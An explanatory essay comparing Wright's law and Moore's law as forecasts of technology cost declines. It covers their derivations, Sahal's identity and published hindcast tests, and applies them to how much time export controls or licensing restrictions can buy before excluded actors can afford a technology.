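# Wright's Law and Moore's Law as Forecasts of When a Controlled Technology Becomes Cheap

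## The two laws and the forecast a restriction needs

Moore's law and Wright's law are two rules for forecasting how fast a technology gets cheaper. Under Moore's law, in the general form researchers now use, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Manufacturers have used such rules to plan production, and governments have used them to justify subsidies. The rules can also help estimate how long a government can keep a technology from particular people. An export control or licensing rule often works only while the technology is expensive, because below a certain price the people it excludes can make the technology themselves or find another seller.

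Suppose a capability costs 100 million dollars today, and the actors a regulator wants to exclude can spend 1 million. They can't afford it until the price falls a hundredfold. The regulator wants to know when that will happen and whether a restriction can delay it.

The answer depends on four quantities. Unit cost, C, is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of the technology. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, chose this measure because it fits almost any product, but they warned that the unit can change over time, as the transistor did when it went from a separate component to part of a chip. A regulator concerned with what excluded actors can do should therefore define the unit as a fixed level of performance. Cumulative production, Z, is the total number of units made up to a given date. The threshold cost, B, is the cost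 at which excluded actors can afford the capability, here $1 million. Time bought is the number of years by which a restriction delays the arrival of B. It can be much shorter than the restriction itself, since a ten-year control gains only one year if the capability would have stayed out of reach for nine years anyway.

### The two formulas

Write C₀ for today's unit cost and t for the number of years from today. Moore's law in its general form is then

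C(t) = C₀ exp(−mt)

where m is the rate of decline. With m at 0.10, cost falls by about 9.5 percent a year and halves roughly every seven years. On a graph with a logarithmic cost axis the path is a straight line against time.

Wright's law has the production count where Moore's law has the calendar:

C = C₀ (Z/Z₀)^(−w)

Here Z₀ is cumulative production today and w is the experience exponent. The line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of Z multiplies unit cost by 2^(−w), so the fractional fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w). An exponent of about 0.32 gives a factor of 0.80 and a learning rate of 20 percent, the figure Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives for solar panels. Engineers often quote the percentage of cost that remains, so an "80 percent curve" means a learning rate of 20 percent.

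Each doubling of cumulative production requires making as many units as have been made so far. At a constant yearly output, each doubling therefore takes about twice as long as the one before, and cost falls more slowly each year. Cost keeps falling at a steady yearly rate only if production keeps growing.

### From one airplane plant to whole industries

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime bomber plant in Seattle, Wright plotted cost and its components against each airplane's place in the production sequence and found a straight line on logarithmic axes. Despite years of data gathering, his evidence was thin by later standards, with sequence numbers below 150 in one data set and below 40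 in the other. Mishina suspects that Wright was not especially committed to cumulative output as the cause. A plant that spends a long time on each airplane and sells few of them hardly has a weekly rate of output to plot, so the sequence number was the practical choice.

Wright's law was also narrow in scope. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe it as originally a conjecture about a given model of airplane in a given plant. Wright said the cost fell because workers became more proficient, fewer design changes disrupted their work, the plant spread its set-up time over more airplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. He avoided calling his result a learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's paper and finds that only one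 is unambiguously organizational learning, since the other two fit ordinary economies of scale equally well.

Wright's version differs slightly from the one above. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of cost-estimating guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, uses Wright's name for a formula that gives the average cost of all units so far, not the cost of the latest one. The exponent is the same in both. If the average cost is A·Z^(−w), the total cost is A·Z^(1−w), and differentiating gives (1 − w)·A·Z^(−w) for the latest unit. The latest unit therefore costs a constant fraction, 1 − w, of the average, and both costs fall at the same learning rate.

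By the 1960s aircraft makers routinely used the rule. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reported the standard pattern, in which the eighth plane took 80 percent as much direct labor as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 percent as much as the fiftieth. The slope depended on whether people or machines set the pace of the work. An 80 percent curve was common where three quarters of the labor was assembly by hand. The figure was about 85 percent when the work was half assembly and half machine work, and about 90 percent when three quarters was machine work. Hirschmann also looked for the pattern in oil refining, where few people expected it, and found a 90 percent curve in the throughput of a single cracking unit. So a forecaster who applies the aircraft figure to a heavily automated industry may be assuming twice the industry's actual learning rate.

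Management consultants went further, extending the curve from direct labor to all costs. The Boston Consulting Group named this the "experience curve" in 1966, and Henderson explains in *The Experience Curve* that the evidence came from semiconductors. The firm compared trade-association price data with the whole industry's accumulated volume and found two patterns. In one, prices fell by about 25 percent, after inflation, with each doubling of volume. In the other, prices in current dollars stayed flat for long periods and then declined steeply for a long time. Henderson took the first pattern to be the law and claimed to find it in "any business, any industry, any cost element, anywhere". He added that its absence was almost a warning of mismanagement, which leaves very little that could count as evidence against it. The second pattern deserves more attention than he gave it, at least from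 regulators, because an excluded actor who buys a technology pays its price, which can stay flat for years.

Later authors applied the rule to a product's total world output. In *Learning by doing* (2026), transhumanist_atom_understander, a pseudonymous writer who has worked in materials research, points out how far this is from Wright's plant, where one workforce got better at one job. The well-known graph of solar panel prices covers decades in which an expanding industry built new factories, and it "seems to measure something else entirely". Thompson similarly judges that the fall in unit cost as cumulative output rises is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but that direct evidence that organizational learning produces it is much weaker.

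### From transistors to technology in general

Gordon Moore's observation was just as specific. In 1965 he was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, and *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) was an article about chips. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but past a certain point so many circuits are defective that the cost per component rises again. At any date, then, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and about 1,000 in 1970, when he expected each component to cost a tenth as much as in 1965. He expected the number to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based these figures on a doubling every year, a trend he had drawn through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

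In the notation used here, a tenfold fall in five years is an m of about 0.46, or a fall of 37 percent a year. Although Moore's name is now associated with forecasts based on time alone, he did not treat production as irrelevant. His forecast for 1970 depended on manufacturers being able to produce such circuits in moderate quantities.

The general law grew out of interest in Moore's forecast. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes how people found that computer speed improved exponentially along with transistor counts, and that hard drives did too, although their performance depends on physics unrelated to transistor density. John Lienhard, Heebyung Koh, Christopher Magee and others then examined products unconnected to computing and proposed that many technologies improve exponentially, mostly at much slower rates. Nagy and colleagues include beer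 production and offshore gas pipelines among them. The exponential curve carried over from chips, but the rate m has to come from each technology's own record. For some technologies m is close to zero. The price of coal, for example, has shown no long-term trend over 150 years after adjusting for inflation.

### What a restriction changes under each law

The two formulas can fit the same past data, but when read as claims about causes, they give different predictions of what would happen if production changed. On the causal reading of Moore's law, as Nagy and colleagues put it, progress is inexorable and depends on time, not on anything that people control. The whole decline in cost is then an exogenous trend, meaning one that would happen whatever the output of the product. A restriction on production or sales would not change m or delay the date when the cost reaches the threshold. The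 regulator could still deny the capability to particular buyers until that date.

On the causal reading of Wright's law, costs fall because people learn by doing. Cumulative production is a proxy for all the effort they have put into making the product, and each unit adds to what they know. A restriction that halves output also halves the rate at which they gain experience, so costs fall more slowly and reach the threshold later.

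How much time a restriction gains depends partly on whose production lowers costs. If a plant learns only from its own production, as with Wright's airplanes, an excluded country that starts its own industry begins near the top of the cost curve, however cheap the product has become elsewhere. If it learns from production worldwide, the newcomer inherits most of the decline in cost, and a control that merely moves production from one country to another gains almost no time.

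Producers may also lose experience when production stops. Wright's law is usually read as assuming that knowledge accumulates without loss, so a halt would leave the unit cost unchanged. But Hirschmann described aircraft plants where workers forgot skills during a stoppage and labor per plane rose, then fell rapidly back toward the old line after the restart. Engineers saw this temporary rise often enough to name it a "scallop". A restriction severe enough to stop production might therefore raise costs for a time, though after a restart they would fall faster than they did originally.

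Two rival rules tie cost to production in other ways. Goddard proposed that cost depends on annual output, through economies of scale alone. Cutting output would then raise unit cost at once, but only until output recovered. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper on learning by doing, progress comes from investment in new equipment, and transhumanist_atom_understander suggests an "Arrow's law" in which efficiency depends on cumulative capital investment. Under that law, banning sales of machine tools would slow the decline in cost more surely than banning sales of the finished product. The law is hard to apply because hardly anyone seems to record total investment in producing a single product. William Nordhaus combined Wright's law with Moore's, attributing part of the decline to production and part to time, which is perhaps closer to what most people would guess.

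### The time to the threshold

Each law turns into a forecast when unit cost is set equal to B. For Moore's law the time to the threshold, T, is

T = ln(C₀/B) / m

The wait depends on today's cost and the threshold cost only through the logarithm of their ratio. An error in the excluded actors' budget therefore changes the forecast less than a proportionally equal error in m. If they can spend twice what the regulator believed, the threshold arrives ln 2/m years sooner, but if m is twice what the regulator expected, the wait is half as long.

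Wright's law gives an amount of production first and a date only afterwards. The cost reaches B when cumulative production reaches

Z = Z₀ (C₀/B)^(1/w)

For the hundredfold fall in the regulator's problem, at a learning rate of 20 percent, that means between 20 and 21 doublings, or more than a million times everything made so far. The date depends on how quickly producers get there. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, then

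T = ln(C₀/B) / (wr)

which is the same as the Moore's law answer whenever m = wr, an equality known as Sahal's identity. If yearly output instead stays flat at q units, the wait is

T = (Z₀/q) [(C₀/B)^(1/w) − 1]

and for any large ratio of C₀ to B it is enormously longer. Time bought is the difference between the T that follows from the restricted path of production and the T that follows from the unrestricted one.

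Wright's law is harder to use than Moore's law because the forecaster must also predict production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, consider Moore's law more convenient, and just as good, for forecasts that assume business as usual. They argue that Wright's law can be used for policy, provided that experience causes costs to fall. Under a restriction, the forecaster has to predict how much output the controls will remove and how much of it producers elsewhere will replace.

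## Why the two laws usually give the same forecast

For most technologies with long records, Moore's law and Wright's law give nearly the same forecast. Industries tend to grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, and while they do, knowing how many units have been made adds almost nothing to a cost forecast based on the year.

### Sahal's identity

Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r:

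Z = Z₀ exp(rt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/r. Putting this into Moore's law, C = C₀ exp(−mt), removes time from the equation:

C = C₀ exp[−(m/r) ln(Z/Z₀)] = C₀ (Z/Z₀)^(−m/r)

This is Wright's law with w = m/r. Sahal published the result in 1979 in a theoretical paper on what engineers then called progress functions. The algebra also works in reverse, so both laws can hold at once, as McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) point out in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*.

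The derivation does not depend on why cost falls. Suppose a technology got cheaper entirely because of research in another industry, while its own output grew exponentially. Its cost would still follow a straight line against cumulative production on logarithmic axes. An analyst could measure a learning rate from that line even though production experience had not lowered the cost.

The identity also lets us read a learning rate as the fall in price over a fixed period, because experience doubles every ln 2/r years. For solar modules, experience doubles about every 2.2 years, and the price has fallen by about 23 percent with each doubling.

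Lafond and colleagues estimated m, r and w for 51 products, so we can compare m/r with w. Over 41 years of data, solar module prices fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, and the exponent they fitted directly to price and experience was 0.380. For transistors the ratio is 0.498/0.582, or 0.86, and the fitted exponent was 0.849. Nagy and colleagues had earlier made the same comparison for 62 technologies with a different fitting method, and their points cluster tightly around the line where the two numbers are equal.

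Eight of the 51 products appear below. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate.

| Product | m | r | m/r | Fitted w | Volatility of output | Volatility of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.849 | 16% | 12% |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.680 | 25% | 15% |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.380 | 20% | 13% |
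| Primary aluminum | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 0.206 | 26% | 4% |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.214 | 0.29 | 0.163 | 36% | 15% |
| Primary magnesium | 0.031 | 0.158 | 0.20 | 0.131 | 63% | 21% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.071 | 57% | 34% |
| Milk | 0.020 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 2.591 | 2% | under 0.1% |

The ratio m/r is well above the fitted exponent for polystyrene, magnesium and wind turbines, for which experience grew erratically. Part of the gap arises because Lafond and colleagues regressed each year's change in log cost on that year's change in log experience, which gives the most weight to years when experience jumped. If cost falls no faster in those years than in others, the fitted exponent comes out below m/r. For wind turbines it is a third lower. Part of the decline in turbine costs may have come with time rather than experience, but a delay between making turbines and learning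 from them would also lower the fitted exponent.

### Why cumulative production looks so smooth

Yearly output often fluctuates widely. Aluminum output, for example, grew by an average of 9 percent a year, with a volatility of 26 percent. Cumulative output still grew almost steadily, because each year's output was small compared with the total.

If an industry's output has long grown at 10 percent a year, its cumulative production is about ten and a half times its latest year's output. If next year's output comes in 20 percent below trend, cumulative production grows by about 8 percent instead of 10. That would be a terrible year for manufacturers, but it would barely show on a graph of cumulative production.

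Lafond and colleagues worked out how strong this smoothing is. They assumed that output grows at an average rate g, and that each year's growth departs from g by a random amount with standard deviation σ. In the long run cumulative production then also grows at about g, and

variance of experience growth ≈ σ² tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, of a small number is almost equal to the number itself. When g is 0.10, tanh(g/2) is therefore about 0.05 and its square root is about 0.22, so a 20 percent volatility of output shrinks to about 4.5 percent. Smoothing is stronger in slow-growing industries. At 2 percent annual growth, the same volatility shrinks to 2 percent.

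A short derivation comes from Zadourian and Klümper (2017), in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*. Let Y be cumulative production divided by the latest year's output. With steady growth, Y settles at 1/(1 − e^(−g)). An unexpectedly good or bad year pushes log Y away from that value, and each year of growth shrinks the deviation by a factor of e^(−g). Adding up the effects of all past shocks gives log Y a variance of σ²/(e^(2g) − 1). The growth of experience depends only on Y, and a small change in log Y changes it by e^g − 1 times as much, in the opposite direction. Its variance is therefore

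σ² (e^g − 1)²/(e^(2g) − 1) = σ² (e^g − 1)/(e^g + 1) = σ² tanh(g/2)

The formula works only for small shocks. When Zadourian and Klümper calculated the exact values numerically, they found sizable deviations from it at high volatility. The formula is also rough for some real products. For solar modules, it gives a volatility of 8 percent, but the measured figure was 13 percent.

Smooth growth in experience makes it hard to tell which law is right. A regression can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time only if the two move differently. When experience grows at a constant rate, its logarithm is a straight line in time, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two laws.

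The choice of law hardly affects the forecast. Lafond and colleagues forecast solar module prices assuming that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate. The natural log of price fell by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's law. At those rates, a tenfold fall in price takes about 19 years under either law, and the two dates are about three weeks apart.

This agreement doesn't confirm either forecast, because both extrapolate the same trend. The cost of building an American coal plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell more than fivefold between 1902 and 1970. It then doubled by 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls, as McNerney and colleagues describe. A forecaster using either law in 1970 would have expected further declines.

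### Milk and the missing early years

Milk is an example of how misleading the identity can be. Over 78 years, its cost fell by 2 percent a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7 percent a year. The fitted exponent of about 2.6 implies a learning rate of 83 percent. Taken literally, this means that milk would cost a sixth as much after cumulative production doubled. But at 0.7 percent a year, doubling takes about a century, and many things besides experience in dairy farming can make milk cheaper in that time. Lafond and colleagues also used a measure of performance in place of the actual cost.

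The high exponent is what one would expect from a time trend forced onto a production axis. In Nordhaus's combined law, let v be the exponent for experience and h the yearly rate of the exogenous trend. If experience grows at rate r, the total rate of decline is

m = vr + h

Fitting Wright's law alone then gives an exponent of w = m/r = v + h/r, so the outside trend h inflates the exponent more when experience grows more slowly. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) reports that Nordhaus estimated a typical h of about 0.01 a year from American data. A trend of that size would add only 0.03 to the exponent for solar modules but about 1.4 for milk.

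The solar exponent isn't a reliable measure of learning. An outside trend of 0.12 a year with no learning would produce the same straight line, and falling prices may themselves have raised output.

Forecasters should still be suspicious of an exponent above 1, because it means that each doubling of experience cuts the cost by more than half. Pueyo found no such exponent among the 62 industry-level estimates by Nagy and colleagues, or among 331 others in a review of energy and manufacturing technologies. Nordhaus considered values between 0 and 0.5 realistic. But seven of the 51 exponents that Lafond and colleagues report are above 1, and in all seven cases experience grew by less than 6 percent a year.

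A set of 1,938 estimates for Indian firms also included high exponents. Pueyo suggests that these firms were catching up by adopting techniques already used elsewhere. Many of the other estimates were negative, so this is only noisy evidence that newcomers inherit cost reductions made elsewhere.

The exponent for milk is so high partly because of a correction for early output. Few records go back to a product's first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier output by assuming it had grown at the same average rate as later output. Cumulative production at the start of the data then equals the first year's output divided by the growth rate. For milk, whose output grew by 0.8 percent a year, that is about 125 times the first year's output. Cumulative production therefore grows slowly from a very large base, which raises the fitted exponent.

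Without the correction, the count of cumulative milk production would start in the first year of data, and the total would grow by an average of about 6 percent a year over the 78 years. The ratio m/r would be about 0.33, which implies an ordinary learning rate of 20 percent, the same as in an airplane factory. This estimate would be worse because it would ignore the large amount of milk that farmers produced before the data began.

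The correction has its own drawback. It assumes exponential growth in the years without data, so it builds some smoothness into the experience series. For titanium dioxide, the correction adds about 32 years' worth of output to nine years of observations. The drawback hardly matters for solar modules, because the correction adds less than one megawatt.

### When the forecasts separate

Under Wright's law, the rate at which unit cost falls at any moment is w times the growth rate of cumulative production, Z. That growth rate is yearly output divided by Z. The two laws' forecasts diverge when that growth rate moves away from its past value and stays there.

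One bad year rarely changes the ratio enough to affect the forecast. Under Wright's law, many years of flat output gradually slow the decline in cost, while a collapse in output immediately brings it almost to a halt. If output accelerates, cost reaches the threshold sooner.

Growth in solar deployment will probably have to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036 if their deployment kept growing at current rates. They forecast a global average cost for solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour using Moore's law, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible slower growth.

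Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, and they leave open which method is best. The difference matters more to a regulator interested in dates. At the 12 percent yearly decline they find for solar equipment and installation, Moore's law would lower the cost to $12 to $15 between about 2045 and 2047. Slower deployment would therefore delay that cost by three to five years if Wright's law is right, but would not delay it if Moore's law is right.

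Past cases in which experience stopped growing exponentially give mixed evidence. McNerney and colleagues had no data on construction costs for American coal plants from 1988 to 1999. A graph of cost against time shows a wide gap between the earlier and later plants, but the two groups join up when cost is plotted against cumulative production, as they should if cost depends on experience more than on time. This is weak support for Wright's law, because costs were roughly flat after the late 1980s and pollution controls had already changed the product. A change in the product also ended the famous experience curve for Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law closely before Ford replaced it with better cars that cost more.

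Other evidence favors Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially. But Magee's team measured experience by yearly patents, and a restriction on manufacturing may not reduce patents in proportion to output.

An effective restriction would also push output off its trend, and the usual databases contain few comparable cases. Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies with growing production, so they dropped the electric range. In the data that Nagy and colleagues collected, yearly output rarely fell by much. Either law can fit such records well, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from the fit about whether halving production would delay the threshold by years or not at all.

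## Tests of the two laws on past cost data

Both laws fit smooth records well, so researchers compare them by hindcasting. They pick a past year, fit each law to the data up to that year, forecast the later costs and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. A formula that fits the old data closely only because it has many parameters will forecast badly.

Wright's law has done slightly better than Moore's in the large tests, but its forecasts in those tests used information about future production that no real forecaster has. The tests are more useful for measuring how wrong a forecast under either law is likely to be.

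### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other areas. Each technology needed at least ten unbroken years of data, in a unit whose function stayed the same throughout. The longest records covered 39 years.

Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, the study tested four formulas. Goddard's law uses annual output, Nordhaus's law combines Moore's and Wright's, and the formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combines cumulative production with annual output. The fourth is Wright's law with a one-year lag.

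For each product, they made forecasts from every possible starting year to every later year in the record. They scored each forecast by the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so predicting half the true cost was as bad as predicting double. Errors grow with the forecast horizon, and forecasts from neighboring years tend to miss in the same direction, so a plain average of the scores would have been hard to interpret. They therefore fitted a statistical model of the errors, in which the square root of the log error rises linearly with the horizon. Each formula has its own starting error and slope, and each product can depart from the average.

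Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. The gap appeared at long horizons, where errors grew slightly faster under Moore's law. This difference in error growth was borderline for rejecting Moore's law in favor of Wright's. Goddard's law was significantly worse than all the others at short horizons, but not much worse overall. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that economies of scale account for much of the predictability.

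The square root of the log error grew by about 0.025 with each year of the forecast horizon under all the formulas. Nagy and colleagues call this 2.5 percent a year, but the errors in cost itself are much larger. Their forecast for solar electricity had an expected error of a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. A regulator judging how far to trust a forecast will therefore learn more from the past volatility of the technology's cost than from comparing Moore's Law with Wright's.

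Nagy and colleagues left Nordhaus's formula out of the final comparison because it fitted the past well but its forecasts had large, inconsistent errors. Its poor performance is unfortunate because it is the one formula that would separate the effect of production from the exogenous trend, which a regulator would need to do to work out what a restriction can achieve.

Sahal's identity suggests why the formula failed. Suppose experience has grown at a steady rate of 0.10 a year while cost fell at 0.05. In Nordhaus's formula, cost declines at a rate of 0.10v + h, where v is the exponent for experience and h is the exogenous trend. Values of v = 0.5 and h = 0 fit the past data as well as v = 0 and h = 0.05, or even v = 2 and h = −0.15. Small random variations in the data determine which pair the regression picks. If the growth rate of experience then falls to 0.05, cost falls at 0.025 a year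 with the first pair, falls at 0.05 with the second, and *rises* at 0.05 with the third. The formula can therefore fit past data almost perfectly and still get the direction of cost change wrong when production slows.

### Five years of data at a time

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line through all the earlier data and read their forecasts from it. If the latest cost lay well above the line, the forecast for the following year showed a sudden drop. Lafond and colleagues started from the latest observed cost and forecast only the change from there. They therefore treated a shock to cost as permanent. If a shortage of materials makes a product 20 percent more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 20 percent.

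Lafond and colleagues applied this method to 51 products, fitting each law to five yearly changes in cost and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. Five changes are few, but using short windows allowed them to make many forecasts from each record. The two laws' errors were highly correlated, so when Moore's law gave a cost that was much too low, Wright's law usually did too. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, but they put little weight on the difference because they had so few forecasts that far ahead.

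Wright's law doesn't clearly fit the full records better either. Lafond and colleagues also list how much year-to-year variation in cost each law leaves unexplained. To three decimal places, Moore's law leaves less unexplained for about two dozen products and Wright's law for about 14, with the rest tied, but most of the differences are tiny.

Products whose experience grew unevenly are the most informative. Nine of the 51 had a volatility of experience above 10 percent. Wright's law fits better for five of them (transistors, DRAM, titanium sponge, solar modules and magnesium) and Moore's law for the other four (hard disks, laser diodes, polystyrene and wind turbines), a split close to what chance would produce. Wright's law has its largest advantage for titanium sponge, the porous raw form of the metal, where it leaves a quarter less variation unexplained than Moore's law does. For hard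 disks, it leaves about a sixth more.

### Knowing future production

In their comparison, Lafond and colleagues put actual future production into Wright's law. A hindcast from 1970 for 1985 used costs only up to 1970 but production up to 1985. Nagy and colleagues also used actual future production in their test.

This is a reasonable way to test whether cost follows production, but it overstates how well Wright's law would forecast in practice. Even with that advantage, Wright's law had only a small lead. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a forecaster who expected twice as much cumulative production as manufacturers delivered would forecast a cost 20 percent too low, on top of any other errors.

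Such mistakes are common. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) describes a comparison of old solar forecasts that Schaeffer published in 2004. Forecasts from experience curves were generally better than engineers' estimates, but neither was very accurate, partly because forecasters had assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50 percent a year, would continue. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, most models of energy and the economy have made the opposite mistake, underestimating the deployment of renewables, and have also overestimated their costs. If Wright's law is right, underestimating deployment would be enough to make the cost forecasts too high.

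A forecaster must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* compares ways of applying Wright's law to electrolyzers, the machines that make hydrogen by splitting water. A forecaster can pool all the world's production, count each region or design separately, or give the parts of a plant their own curves. These choices led to materially different cost forecasts even at the same learning rate. The hindcasts of industry-wide data used one production total for each product. If a control split the world market in two, forecasters would again have to decide whether to pool production or count each market separately.

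### Why Alberth found a larger gap

An earlier test favored Wright's law much more strongly. Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth's 2008 article found the experience curve vastly superior to an exogenous time trend. They say their own results are closer to those of Nagy and colleagues.

Alberth's working paper of the previous year explains the method for testing experience curves and covers 12 technologies, including nuclear plants, gas turbines, solar modules, Brazilian ethanol, DRAM and the Model T. Alberth fitted a curve to the first two data points, forecast the cost after one to six further doublings of cumulative production, then added the next data point and repeated the procedure. Each forecast was therefore for a given amount of production rather than a given date. One doubling typically took two to six years, and three took six to 12.

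That choice probably matters a good deal. The records for Sony's laser diodes cover 13 doublings in 12 years and those for DRAM cover almost 21 in 24 years, while those for nuclear plants cover only two in 18. Cumulative production in a young industry starts near zero, so it doubles quickly at first and more slowly later. If costs follow experience, a time trend fitted to the early years will predict too fast a decline, and the error will grow with every doubling. In the larger data sets, many products were already mature and their experience grew steadily, so the two laws' forecasts could differ only slightly. The gap may also come from the small sample, since only four of Alberth's technologies still had data at six doublings ahead.

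Alberth's errors were centered on zero in logarithms, so an experience curve was about as likely to be too high as too low. But the average cost in money was higher than the forecast, especially at long horizons. If a forecast is 10 dollars and the true cost is equally likely to be 5 or 20, the errors balance in logarithms, yet the average cost is 12.50. The average is therefore the better forecast for setting a budget, while the median gives an even chance of being early or late.

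Forecast errors that center on zero can also be large compared with the fall in cost being forecast. For combined-cycle gas turbines, which recover waste heat to generate more electricity, the forecasts two doublings ahead missed by up to 18 percent, while the cost of their electricity had fallen by only 22 percent over almost four doublings.

Forecasts of how much production it would take to reach a given cost were much worse. Alberth calculated how much extra buyers would have to spend in total on a new technology before it became as cheap as the old one. For Brazilian ethanol, buyers had spent about 70 percent of that total before the forecast came within a factor of ten of it. Alberth warns that an error of only 0.02 in the learning rate can greatly change the break-even point.

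A regulator waiting for a hundredfold fall in cost has the same problem. The fall takes 18.5 doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 22 percent and 23.2 at 18 percent, so the lower rate requires about 25 times as much production. If production grows exponentially, the lower rate lengthens the wait only modestly. If a restriction holds yearly output flat, the wait is also about 25 times as long.

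### How large an error to expect

Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast errors should grow under Moore's law. They assumed that the logarithm of cost falls by m each year on average, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates m from n past yearly changes and extends it t years beyond the latest cost. The forecast then has an error in log cost with

variance = K² (t + t²/n)

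The first term, K²t, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so the variances sum to K²t after t years. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly.

The term K²t²/n comes from error in the estimated trend. The trend is the average of n yearly changes, so its variance is K²/n. Any error in it is repeated in every year of the forecast, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large. This term equals the term for future shocks, K²t, when t = n. When a forecast covers more years than the past data, most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the estimated trend, and more past data would reduce it. Over shorter horizons, most of it comes from unpredictable shocks.

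Forecasters also have to estimate K, which multiplies the expected squared error by a further (n − 1)/(n − 3), where n is the number of past changes. This factor is 2 when n is 5 and about 1.07 when n is 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the mean squared errors were about twice the predicted size. They attribute this to correlated shocks. A year in which cost rises above the trend tends to be followed by another, so the shocks cancel less than independent shocks would.

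They added this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change. The variance becomes

K² [−2θ + (1 + 2(n − 1)θ/n + θ²)(t + t²/n)] / (1 + θ²)

For long records and horizons, this is close to the original variance multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). They found that θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors, which makes the multiplier about 1.9.

Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 to fit the errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the weighted average was only 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore also include the effects of other problems, such as trends that change over time. The corrected formula is a useful summary of past errors but weak evidence about their cause.

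Their forecast for solar modules shows the effect of the correction. The price in 2013 was 82 cents per watt, and 33 yearly changes gave m = 0.10 and K = 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the median forecast is 15 cents. The original formula gives a standard deviation of 0.76 in log price, and the corrected one gives 1.03. The corrected figure is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 in price, so the range within one standard deviation of the median is about 5 to 42 cents. The chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is about 1 percent without the correction and 5 percent with it.

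If log price falls by 0.10 a year, an error of 1.03 in log price equals about ten years of progress. Even a forecaster with one of the longer cost records, for a technology known for its steady trend, should not be surprised if a 17-year forecast is off by a decade.

Farmer and Lafond found that costs were noisier for faster-improving technologies. Across the technologies in their data, K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76m. A cost falling at 0.50 a year would then have a K of about 0.40, seven times that of a cost falling at 0.05. Dividing K by m converts cost errors into years and gives 0.80 for the fast technology and 1.16 for the slow one. The fast technology's future cost is harder to predict, but the date when it reaches a given cost is, if anything, easier to predict.

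Lafond and colleagues derived a similar formula for Wright's law. If the forecaster knows future production and shocks are independent, then

variance = σ² [t + (t²/n) × r_f²/(r_p² + s²)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shocks around Wright's law, r_f is the average future growth rate of experience, r_p is the average past rate and s is the volatility of past growth. If experience has grown steadily and keeps growing at the same rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law.

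Uneven past growth in experience improves the forecast because it shows more clearly how cost responds to experience. Slower future growth also reduces the error, because the forecast extrapolates over fewer doublings. If a restriction halves the growth of experience, the part of the variance due to the uncertain exponent falls to a quarter of its size. This improvement depends on Wright's law being true and the restriction's effect on output being known, and the hindcasts tested neither condition.

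Forecasts generally improved with more data. Farmer and Lafond found that the errors of Moore's law forecasts kept shrinking as the fitting window grew from four yearly changes to 16. If trends changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. In Alberth's tests, however, forecasts based on more data were less biased but about 50 percent more scattered, and giving extra weight to recent years had a similar effect. Alberth considered these findings sensitive to the small sample.

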